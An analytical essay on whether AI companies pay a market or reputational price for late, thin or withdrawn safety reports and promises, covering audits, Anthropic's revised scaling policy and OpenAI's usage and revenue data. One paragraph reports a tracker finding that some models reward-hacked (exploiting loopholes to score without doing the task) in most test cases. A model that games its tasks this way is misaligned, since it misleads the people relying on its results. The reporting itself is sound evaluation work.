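Length is the easiest sign of thinness to measure. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, or roughly 21,600 each. The ones they class as system cards averaged 30,700 words. GPT-6 Astra's system card has about 28,000, while a six-page report would have perhaps 3,000.

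xAI shows how a company can publish on schedule and still tell readers little. After Grok 4 it produced the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Yet Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with any extensive documentation. One test recurs through the series: xAI sends the model a private set of single requests that break its rules, and another model grades whether Grok refused. Reusing a test makes it easier to compare models over time, but a set of one-off requests cannot show what happens when a user keeps pushing for several turns.

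SpaceXAI (a newer trading name of xAI) wrote in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* that the card's main purpose was to detail the model's capabilities, so that readers would know where it was most useful. That may be what a buyer wants, but it is more a product description than a safety report. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* comes closer to the White House list. It names uses that the model does not suit, such as autonomous high-stakes decisions in medicine or law without human oversight. The company also said that, unless noted otherwise, it tested the final version that customers use.

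Even a long report can fail to settle the question it was written to answer. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which gave enough detail for readers to dispute its conclusions. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's upper threshold for biological weapons, but he rejected the company's finding on a threshold for autonomy, which concerns how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up that research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, though one Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability. He complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold.

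### The British lawmakers' letter

In late August 2025, five months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories, who included Lord Browne of Ladyton, called the delay in safety reporting "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". xAI's record was worse, since it had published no safety report for Grok 4 until that month, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

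PauseAI's case against Google rests on two of the Seoul commitments. One required signatories to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google told Fortune in April that it had tested the model internally before release, and a company can assess risks on time but report them late, so PauseAI accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of that commitment. Its accusation is stronger on the other, which required signatories to explain how, if at all, outside bodies such as governments took part in the assessment. Fortune had asked Google whether Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, and Google did not answer.

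The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, which would have closed the "experimental" loophole. They also asked for a safety report on every future release, on a fixed timetable, and for the names of the agencies and firms that tested each model, with exact dates.

Google replied through a spokesperson that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments. The spokesperson added that Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google had withheld this information in April, and its disclosure is the letter's only known result. The spokesperson did not say when the institute had tested the model, what it had found, or who the other testers were. The letter had no legal force, and no customer or investor is known to have acted on it.

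### Three audits and how they work

Case histories include only the lapses that somebody noticed. Audits allow a fairer comparison because they apply the same questions to every company in a group, though they differ a good deal from one another in what they measure.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted word for word from the text, and scored 16 companies on them, for a total of 480 judgements. A company scored 1 if a search found its own documents showing that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers gathered documents up to 31 December 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool, and excluded leaks and press reports.

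OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies, each scoring at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies by expert judgement. The institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. It drew on company documents, outside tests, journalism and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven academics and advocates then graded the companies in the areas they knew, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), weighing the indicators within each area as they saw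 fit. FLI averaged their grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. FLI also reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has no published safety framework. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu, so its framework was more than a year overdue by mid-2026. This delay has attracted far less attention than Google's 22-day delay.

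The third audit is by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about such things as training data, the model itself and its use after release. The average was 41 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the fall in scores comes from changes to the test, as the researchers had replaced some indicators and made others stricter. But companies had also become less willing to take part. Of those the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and only 30% in 2025.

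The table puts the five main developers side by side. FLI's earlier scores come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | White House study | FLI, December 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% or more | 2.67 | 2.66 | Down by less than 10 points |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.31 | 2.28 | Down by 14 points |
| Google | 60% or more | 2.08 | 2.01 | Down by less than 10 points |
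| Meta | 60% or more | 1.10 | 1.32 | 31, down by 29 points |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 1.17 | 0.65 | 14, first time scored |

Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI's grade from FLI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, across the boundary at 2.3. FLI also added two indicators and a new reviewer in that edition, which could easily explain a change that small. xAI's fall of 0.52 is harder to dismiss, although this was also the first time xAI declined to answer the survey.

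xAI does badly in all the audits, but the results for OpenAI and Meta vary. Among the six companies that the Stanford group has scored every year since 2023, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. But OpenAI led the White House study and came second in FLI's ranking. The rankings can differ because a company can publish long reports on dangerous capabilities, which raises its FLI score, while disclosing little about its training data, which lowers its Stanford score.

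Stanford found that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, especially about how they build their models. That would fit the idea that customers might help enforce promises, since professional buyers ask more questions than consumers do, but there are only four such companies and one of them is IBM. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, and that no incentive affects the whole industry.

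### What scoring from public evidence misses

In the White House study, a score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights, for example, so the 17% average for security may reflect secrecy more than weak protection.

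Audits can also score a company too high. FLI admits that it cannot verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. Wang and colleagues excluded journalism, so news reports about OpenAI's Superalignment pledge could not lower the company's score, and OpenAI ranked first.

Yes-or-no scoring doesn't account for timing either. The seven indicators on public reporting cover what a company publishes and set no deadline. GPT-4o's system card was about three months late, but it was public well before the end of 2024, so the delay could not have lowered OpenAI's score.

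Tests of models can give quite a different picture from scores for documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of such tests that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did this 62.8% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google had published a model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and FLI ranks Google DeepMind third. Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best on another test, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a document.

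The auditors are not entirely disinterested. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on OpenAI's board, though Gray Swan says it pays for its own public tests and controls the findings. FLI gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with FLI's politics. The White House study and the Transparency Index share two researchers and much of their method, so neither independently confirms the other. One of those researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses this and states that the scores were final before he left.

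All three audits also look at a handful of prominent companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis did a broader review, covering 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that particular model, and nine had one by launch day. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, and most of these releases broke no promise because the developer had never made one. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Such a count would show how many minor releases went out without a card and without any journalist asking for one.

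### Audit ranks and company size

A quick comparison shows no sign that customers punish poor disclosure heavily. If they did, companies with low scores should on the whole be smaller or grow more slowly. Google has the highest total sales of the five developers, followed by Meta, with OpenAI and Anthropic some way behind and xAI last. FLI's order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The rank correlation between the two orders (1 if identical, −1 if reversed) is 0.1 or 0.2, depending on whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the higher sales. In the White House study, Apple has the lowest score, though it is one of the most valuable companies in the world.

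Revenue growth matches FLI's safety grades more closely, since Anthropic and OpenAI have the best grades and have grown much faster than Google or Meta. But young companies usually grow faster than large, established ones, regardless of their safety reports.

Five companies are too few to show a statistically significant relationship unless it is perfect. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and 2 of those are an exact match or an exact reversal, so chance alone would produce one of these 1.7% of the time. If two neighbours swap places, the probability of a result at least that close, in either direction, rises to 10 in 120, or 8.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Using all nine companies in FLI's index helps only a little, because the correlation would still have to reach about 0.7.

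Including more companies would not remove the other difficulties. Rich companies can afford large safety teams and 30,000-word reports, so a link between revenue and good scores might only show that money pays for disclosure. FLI also chooses companies mainly because they have, or recently had, some of the most capable models. If a developer lost so many customers over a broken promise that it stopped building leading models, FLI would eventually drop it from the index, and a comparison of the remaining companies would miss the penalty.

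There is also no proper comparison group. Between May 2024 and August 2025, four of the five developers had a late, thin or missing report, and only Anthropic did not. A study comparing Anthropic with the other four could not separate the effect of its disclosure from the effects of its products, prices and other differences. Customers had only one option too. In the spring of 2025, someone who wanted to leave Google over the missing card, and would accept only a developer with a clean record on system cards, could choose only Anthropic among the five.

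## Case histories: safety promises withdrawn or rewritten

Anthropic has the cleanest record on system cards of any developer. It had also made the best-known promise of restraint, to stop training new models if its safeguards fell behind, but withdrew it in February 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also made their restraint depend on what rivals do, and were criticized much less for it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

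Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The changelog at the end of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the October 2024 version as maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Anthropic's commitment always had an exception, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace in their review for GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened this to any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would have had to press the American government to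 act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

Anthropic also amended the policy several times before and after the February 2026 rewrite. The table lists the changes most relevant to what it had promised.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Thorough tests after six months of improvements to a model, up from three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
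| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more general promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research excludes cases where AI tools only make up for a slowdown from other causes |

The May 2025 amendment came just before Anthropic first had to meet the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level was many people getting round a model's safeguards, which has little to do with staff stealing the model. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, gives another explanation in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Some colleagues had understood the standard to cover technically skilled staff with authorised access, and he thinks Anthropic could not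 have met that version in the time it had. Both explanations may be right, but Anthropic still narrowed the requirement when it was about to become burdensome.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delay a model in two situations. If Anthropic is building a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Anthropic makes no such commitment for a close race against at least one careless rival, the situation people most feared.

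### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. In the policy, Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful developer paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

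No law required those rivals to pause either. Anthropic cited an "anti-regulatory political climate", according to Futurism. Karnofsky had expected for some time that regulation would fall short, so his main reason for the change was the flaws he saw in the old policy.

One flaw was that Anthropic could not have met the requirements. Most people understood the higher safety levels to mean protecting a model from theft by state-backed hackers. Such models might arrive within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect them by then except by pausing, possibly for years. He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone, because he thinks a company that stopped work without compelling evidence of high risk would seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised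 trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's own judgement. The company decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and would have to pause if it decided that one had. He does not think it made any unreasonable decisions, but he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were not dangerous enough to cross the threshold. This is a problem for the theory of reputation as a bond. If the firm that would suffer the penalty also decides whether the threshold has been crossed, a larger penalty gives it more reason to decide that it hasn't.

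### The critics' answer

In Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), an engineer who had recommended Anthropic's products accepts the company's reasoning for dropping a safety promise, and is alarmed because he finds it sound. He argues that the industry's strongest commitment disappeared once it became a disadvantage, without anyone having to lie. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it removed it, though he does not claim that the growth caused the change. He also dismisses pledges to slow down only if every rival verifiably does the same, because he thinks one rival will always refuse.

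Futurism called Anthropic's justification spurious, arguing that the company could have kept leading by example. It also noted that on the day of the change, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cut off Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, unless it loosened its limits on military use. But those limits concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the timing is weak evidence of why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn.

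Williams and Freund argue that while Anthropic's promise to pause was in force, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulators. They think a report that admits the risk is unacceptably high, but justifies the release anyway, will not provoke the same reaction. They still ended up fairly positive about the new policy, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company would not keep.

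A promise that a company keeps only while the sacrifice is small can still influence what it does. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for biological weapons, which took work from many departments that had other priorities. He thinks the policy worked because leaders had publicly declared the goal and missing it would have been embarrassing. He helped design the policy and so has reason to think well of it, but his account is plausible, and it fits the idea that a reputational bond can secure promises that require moderate sacrifice. The criticism that such a promise has no binding force is right about the promise to pause, which had value only in circumstances where keeping it would require a very large sacrifice.

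Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the new policy among Anthropic's retreats, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered with a list of costly choices. They included a delay to its Mythos model, its clash with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The choices suggest that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue for things they believe in, but a bond is meant to hold a company to a promise after its leaders have changed their minds.

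The condition that most worried Karnofsky arrived within nine months, when Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Karnofsky believed the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown once the equivalent line was crossed. Anthropic had revised the definition twice since February, so the old line may not have been crossed on the same day.

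Critics can argue that Anthropic dropped its requirement to stop shortly before that requirement would have applied. Karnofsky can argue that the company was willing to admit crossing the line because the admission no longer forced it to stop. A company selling shares also has a strong legal reason to disclose such things, which would explain the announcement on its own.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

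OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 revision lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote, but without that last condition.

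When Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it argued that one company's precautions lose much of their value to society if others do not adopt them. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later. Also in February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, needed no such revision. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model would not cross them if it added nothing to what people could already do with a rival's model.

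By February 2026, customers could not find a developer among these four that would hold back regardless of what its rivals did. The theory's third prediction therefore gives a reason to expect few customers to switch between them over this issue.

### Is an announced revision a breach?

In the 1981 model, a firm that announces lower quality deceives nobody, and buyers then pay less or go elsewhere. On that view, Anthropic did no wrong when it revised its policy in February 2026, since it published the new policy, explained it and had always reserved the right to revise it. A California law now requires large developers to publish their reasons for material changes, so it also allows revisions that are explained.

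Klein and Leffler, however, define a contract by what buyers expect, and Anthropic had encouraged people to expect more than the text guaranteed. Karnofsky writes that it was easy to think the company had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Williams and Freund add that the company failed to correct this impression. By this standard, the revision broke a contract with people who believed the promise was binding and had committed something because of it, though readers who knew about the footnote lost much less.

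The harm from a changed promise depends more on how much people had committed than on whether they were paying customers. A monthly subscriber who dislikes the new policy can leave within weeks. The engineer at Tech Trenches had built his workflow around Claude and vouched for the company by name, and he says he is the one who lost. Employees may have committed more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice once candidates told them it mattered. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates say so to fit in. Lawmakers relied on these policies too. Williams and Freund report that such frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

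When customers have paid in advance, openly revising a promise can be partly like cheating. Suppose the period in the earlier worked example is a year, and customers pay 8.30 at the start. If the firm announces after two months that it is switching to the shoddy version, and switches immediately, it saves 2.50 per unit over the remaining ten months, which is ten-twelfths of the 3 it would save in a full year. If the change took effect only when existing contracts ran out, the firm would save nothing on them.

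Anthropic's customers did not lose in this way, because the company kept all its existing safeguards. The withdrawn promise concerned future models, so the Claude they were paying for was no worse in March than in January, and the reputation model gives little reason to expect its price to fall. The change also coincided with the Pentagon dispute, which may have won Anthropic some customers and lost it others, so sales figures from that spring cannot be used to isolate the effect of the policy change. The Tech Trenches essay shows that one customer relied on the promise, but not that he or anyone else was paying extra for it.

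### New promises, and how to check them

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a promise broader than anything in the company's written policy. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote, "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," taking as long as necessary to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. He added that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". The policy then in force committed Anthropic to delay a model only if the company had a clear lead or its rivals were careful too. Amodei's promise had no such condition, and he did not explain how to reconcile it with the policy.

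Eleven days later Amodei wrote that pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover that it could not.

The essay also contained more specific steps. Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is a real sacrifice in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but it is far shorter than the pause Karnofsky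 feared under the old policy, since a two-year pause would be about 17 times as long.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports another new rule, under which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. In September the company had also promised to let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks this promise has not "entirely survived contact with reality", because the laboratories have let evaluators in but withhold some intellectual property from them.

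The table compares how far outsiders could check each promise.

| Promise | Who could check it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pace training and deployment until confident of safety | Nobody outside | A definition of "confident" |
| Delay pre-training until January 2027 | Evaluators inside the company | A published start date and the standard for starting |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for research | Evaluators inside the company | A public record of dates |
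| Give evaluators access like an employee's | The evaluators | A list of what the company withholds |

Some of Anthropic's non-binding goals are easier to check than its promises. In February 2026 it set a goal of matching outside hackers at finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with the results of its reward programmes for hackers. The company judged its own success, but it had published the deadline and the method of comparison in advance, so a failure would have been visible. Outsiders will also be able to check whether Anthropic meets its plan, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

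Outsiders could check Amodei's listing-day promise if Anthropic published, before each large training run, what evidence it requires to start the run, and if an outside evaluator could then say publicly whether the company had that evidence. The evaluator would need the right to publish a disagreement without Anthropic's approval. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could also commit to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, which an auditor could verify from the accounts.

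A checkable promise is still worth little if the company can change it overnight. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so customers, employees and lawmakers may get no warning. If Anthropic had to give six months' notice before weakening a commitment, people who relied on it would have time to leave, and the company could not drop it the week it became expensive to keep.

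## Usage and revenue data: what customers did after the lapses

OpenAI has had more known lapses than most AI developers, and it has published user numbers since 2023. ChatGPT kept growing through every lapse, but OpenAI's figures are too coarse to show a modest loss of users. The data on business customers are more mixed.

### ChatGPT's users

ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, lists the weekly user numbers OpenAI has announced. The table shows most of them alongside the main lapses and two other events.

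| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous row | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – | – |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 11 million | OpenAI closed the Superalignment team and released GPT-4o without a system card |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | 43 million | Deep research came out before its system card |
| July 2025 | About 700 million | 50 million | GPT-4.1 came out without a system card |
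| October 2025 | 800 million | 33 million | No major lapse |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million | 25 million | No major lapse |
| End of August 2026 | Over 1 billion | 17 million | Boycott over the Pentagon deal; Hugging Face attack |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million or more | OpenAI released GPT-6 |

Growth did not slow after the lapses of 2024 and early 2025. Before GPT-6 came out in September 2026, it was fastest in the months around the two late or missing reports of 2025. It started to slow in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI had no new late or missing reports. Growth between February and August 2026, when both the boycott and the attack happened, was the slowest since the summer of 2024, but the slowdown had started more than six months before the boycott.

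The series provides very little information about May 2024, because OpenAI published no figure between November 2023 and August 2024. At the average rate of growth, ChatGPT would have had about 166 million weekly users when the safety researchers left. If 10 million people had quit in protest and come back by August, the two published figures would be the same as if nobody had left.

OpenAI also chooses when to announce a figure and which measure to use. It aimed to have one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and reached that number about eight months late. In June 2026 it had announced one billion monthly users instead, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A monthly count includes everyone who used ChatGPT at least once that month, so it cannot be lower than the weekly count. ChatGPT therefore probably had fewer than a billion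 weekly users in June, and may have had only slightly more than in February.

Most of these people pay nothing, so OpenAI would lose little subscription revenue if they left. By December 2026 more than 100 million people were paying, or roughly one for every twelve weekly users. ITHome gives media estimates of about 15.5 million at the end of 2024 and 35 million in mid-2025. In February 2026 OpenAI claimed over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. It had claimed one million business customers in November 2025, according to a report reposted by 1001rss, but that figure isn't comparable with the 9 million because it counts companies rather than people.

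### Revenue

OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its run rate at year-end was higher, at about $20 billion, because later months had brought in more than earlier ones. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal.

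| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $20 billion | Half of the August figure, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) called roughly double |
| End of June 2026 | About $30 billion | Calculated from later growth rates |
| Mid-August 2026 | Over $40 billion | People with knowledge of the matter |
| End of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | OpenAI's chief financial officer |
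| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | People familiar with the matter |

Two reports support the June estimate. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), a Financial Times article, reported in August that the run rate had risen 35% since the quarter began. OpenAI later claimed growth of more than 70% for the whole quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Both figures imply a run rate of about $30 billion at the start of the quarter.

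Reports in late September put OpenAI's run rate for that month near $70 billion. The figure went uncorrected for about ten days, until *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) revised it to $50 billion. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), the higher number counted gross revenue from partnerships to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic. Because the counting method can change OpenAI's run rate by $20 billion, a simple comparison of the two companies' revenues is a poor way to look for a penalty for broken promises.

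OpenAI's revenue run rate, by its own measure, grew by about $10 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $20 billion in the third quarter, which began just before the Hugging Face attack. Third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the rise to new models, price cuts and AI agents.

The run rate was then flat for two months and ended November nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. The Wall Street Journal's sources mainly blamed a lackluster model, GPT-6.2. California's lawsuit came on 16 November, too late to explain a stall that began in October, and spending on AI had slowed across the industry. The safety incidents may still have reduced OpenAI's sales, since the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards. Any sales lost that way are a cost of the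 incidents but not a reputational loss, because the customers were willing to buy.

### Business customers

Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that OpenAI lost something. Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and pays bills for more than 70,000 American businesses, reports each month what share of them pay each AI developer. Its data come from actual payments rather than survey answers, which can differ from what people do. The figures below use the method Ramp followed until spring 2026.

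| Month | Paying OpenAI | Paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| February 2026 | 34.4% | 24.4% |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |

(The monthly changes that Ramp reported imply the February figure for OpenAI and both March figures.)

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, which Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) called a stunning reversal. On these numbers, OpenAI lost about one in eight of its business customers in four months. But Ramp then changed its method to better capture large companies' spending, as Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) explains, and most of that loss disappears over the longer run. With the new method, 40.6% of firms were paying OpenAI in both October 2025 and October 2026, according to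 Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic's share rose from 16.6% to 44.8%. The market grew over that year, and Anthropic won most of the growth.

Kharazian (2026) notes in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that Ramp counts a firm as a customer however little it pays, and that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn on its platform. A few large customers could therefore cut their spending sharply without visibly changing the share of firms counted as customers.

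Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates shares of spending instead. In December 2025 it estimated that OpenAI's share of company spending on language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and gains if buyers regard Claude as the market leader, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. Ramp's payment data show the same trends.

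### Safety or coding?

The timing of Anthropic's gains gives little support to the idea that customers rewarded it for keeping more promises, though it also has the best safety grades of the large developers. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic's share on Ramp jumped 3.6 points to 7% in March 2025. That was ten months after the Superalignment team closed and in the middle of a run of late reports from OpenAI and Google. The share then rose steadily for more than a year, with no jump that matches a particular lapse.

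Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October 2026, and customer support, the next category he mentions, for 13.3%. Programmers can easily judge whether a model writes good code, but few have any reason to check how many days passed between its release and its system card.

Performance isn't the whole explanation either. In *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, pointed out that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Code and cheaper. Anthropic was also short of computing power and limited customers' usage, yet it won about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time. He suggested that Claude had become "cool" and that choosing it had become a sign of identity.

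If he is right, Anthropic has brand capital, since its name lets it charge more for a comparable product. But customers may value the name because they associate it with taste, or because Anthropic defied the Pentagon, and neither reason depends on whether the company publishes its risk reports. One of Kharazian's examples is Senator Brian Schatz, who led the 2024 letter asking OpenAI about its computing pledge. Schatz said he started using Claude in the wake of the Pentagon deal, more than a year and a half after that letter.

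Price also became more important during the summer. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Fable 5, Anthropic's best and most expensive model, accounted for only 6% of the tokens (the units of text by which developers bill) that businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month. GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much as Fable 5 and brought in about a third more revenue. Businesses that pass over the strongest model because of its price seem unlikely to pay much for a better safety record, unless they think it protects their own data or operations.

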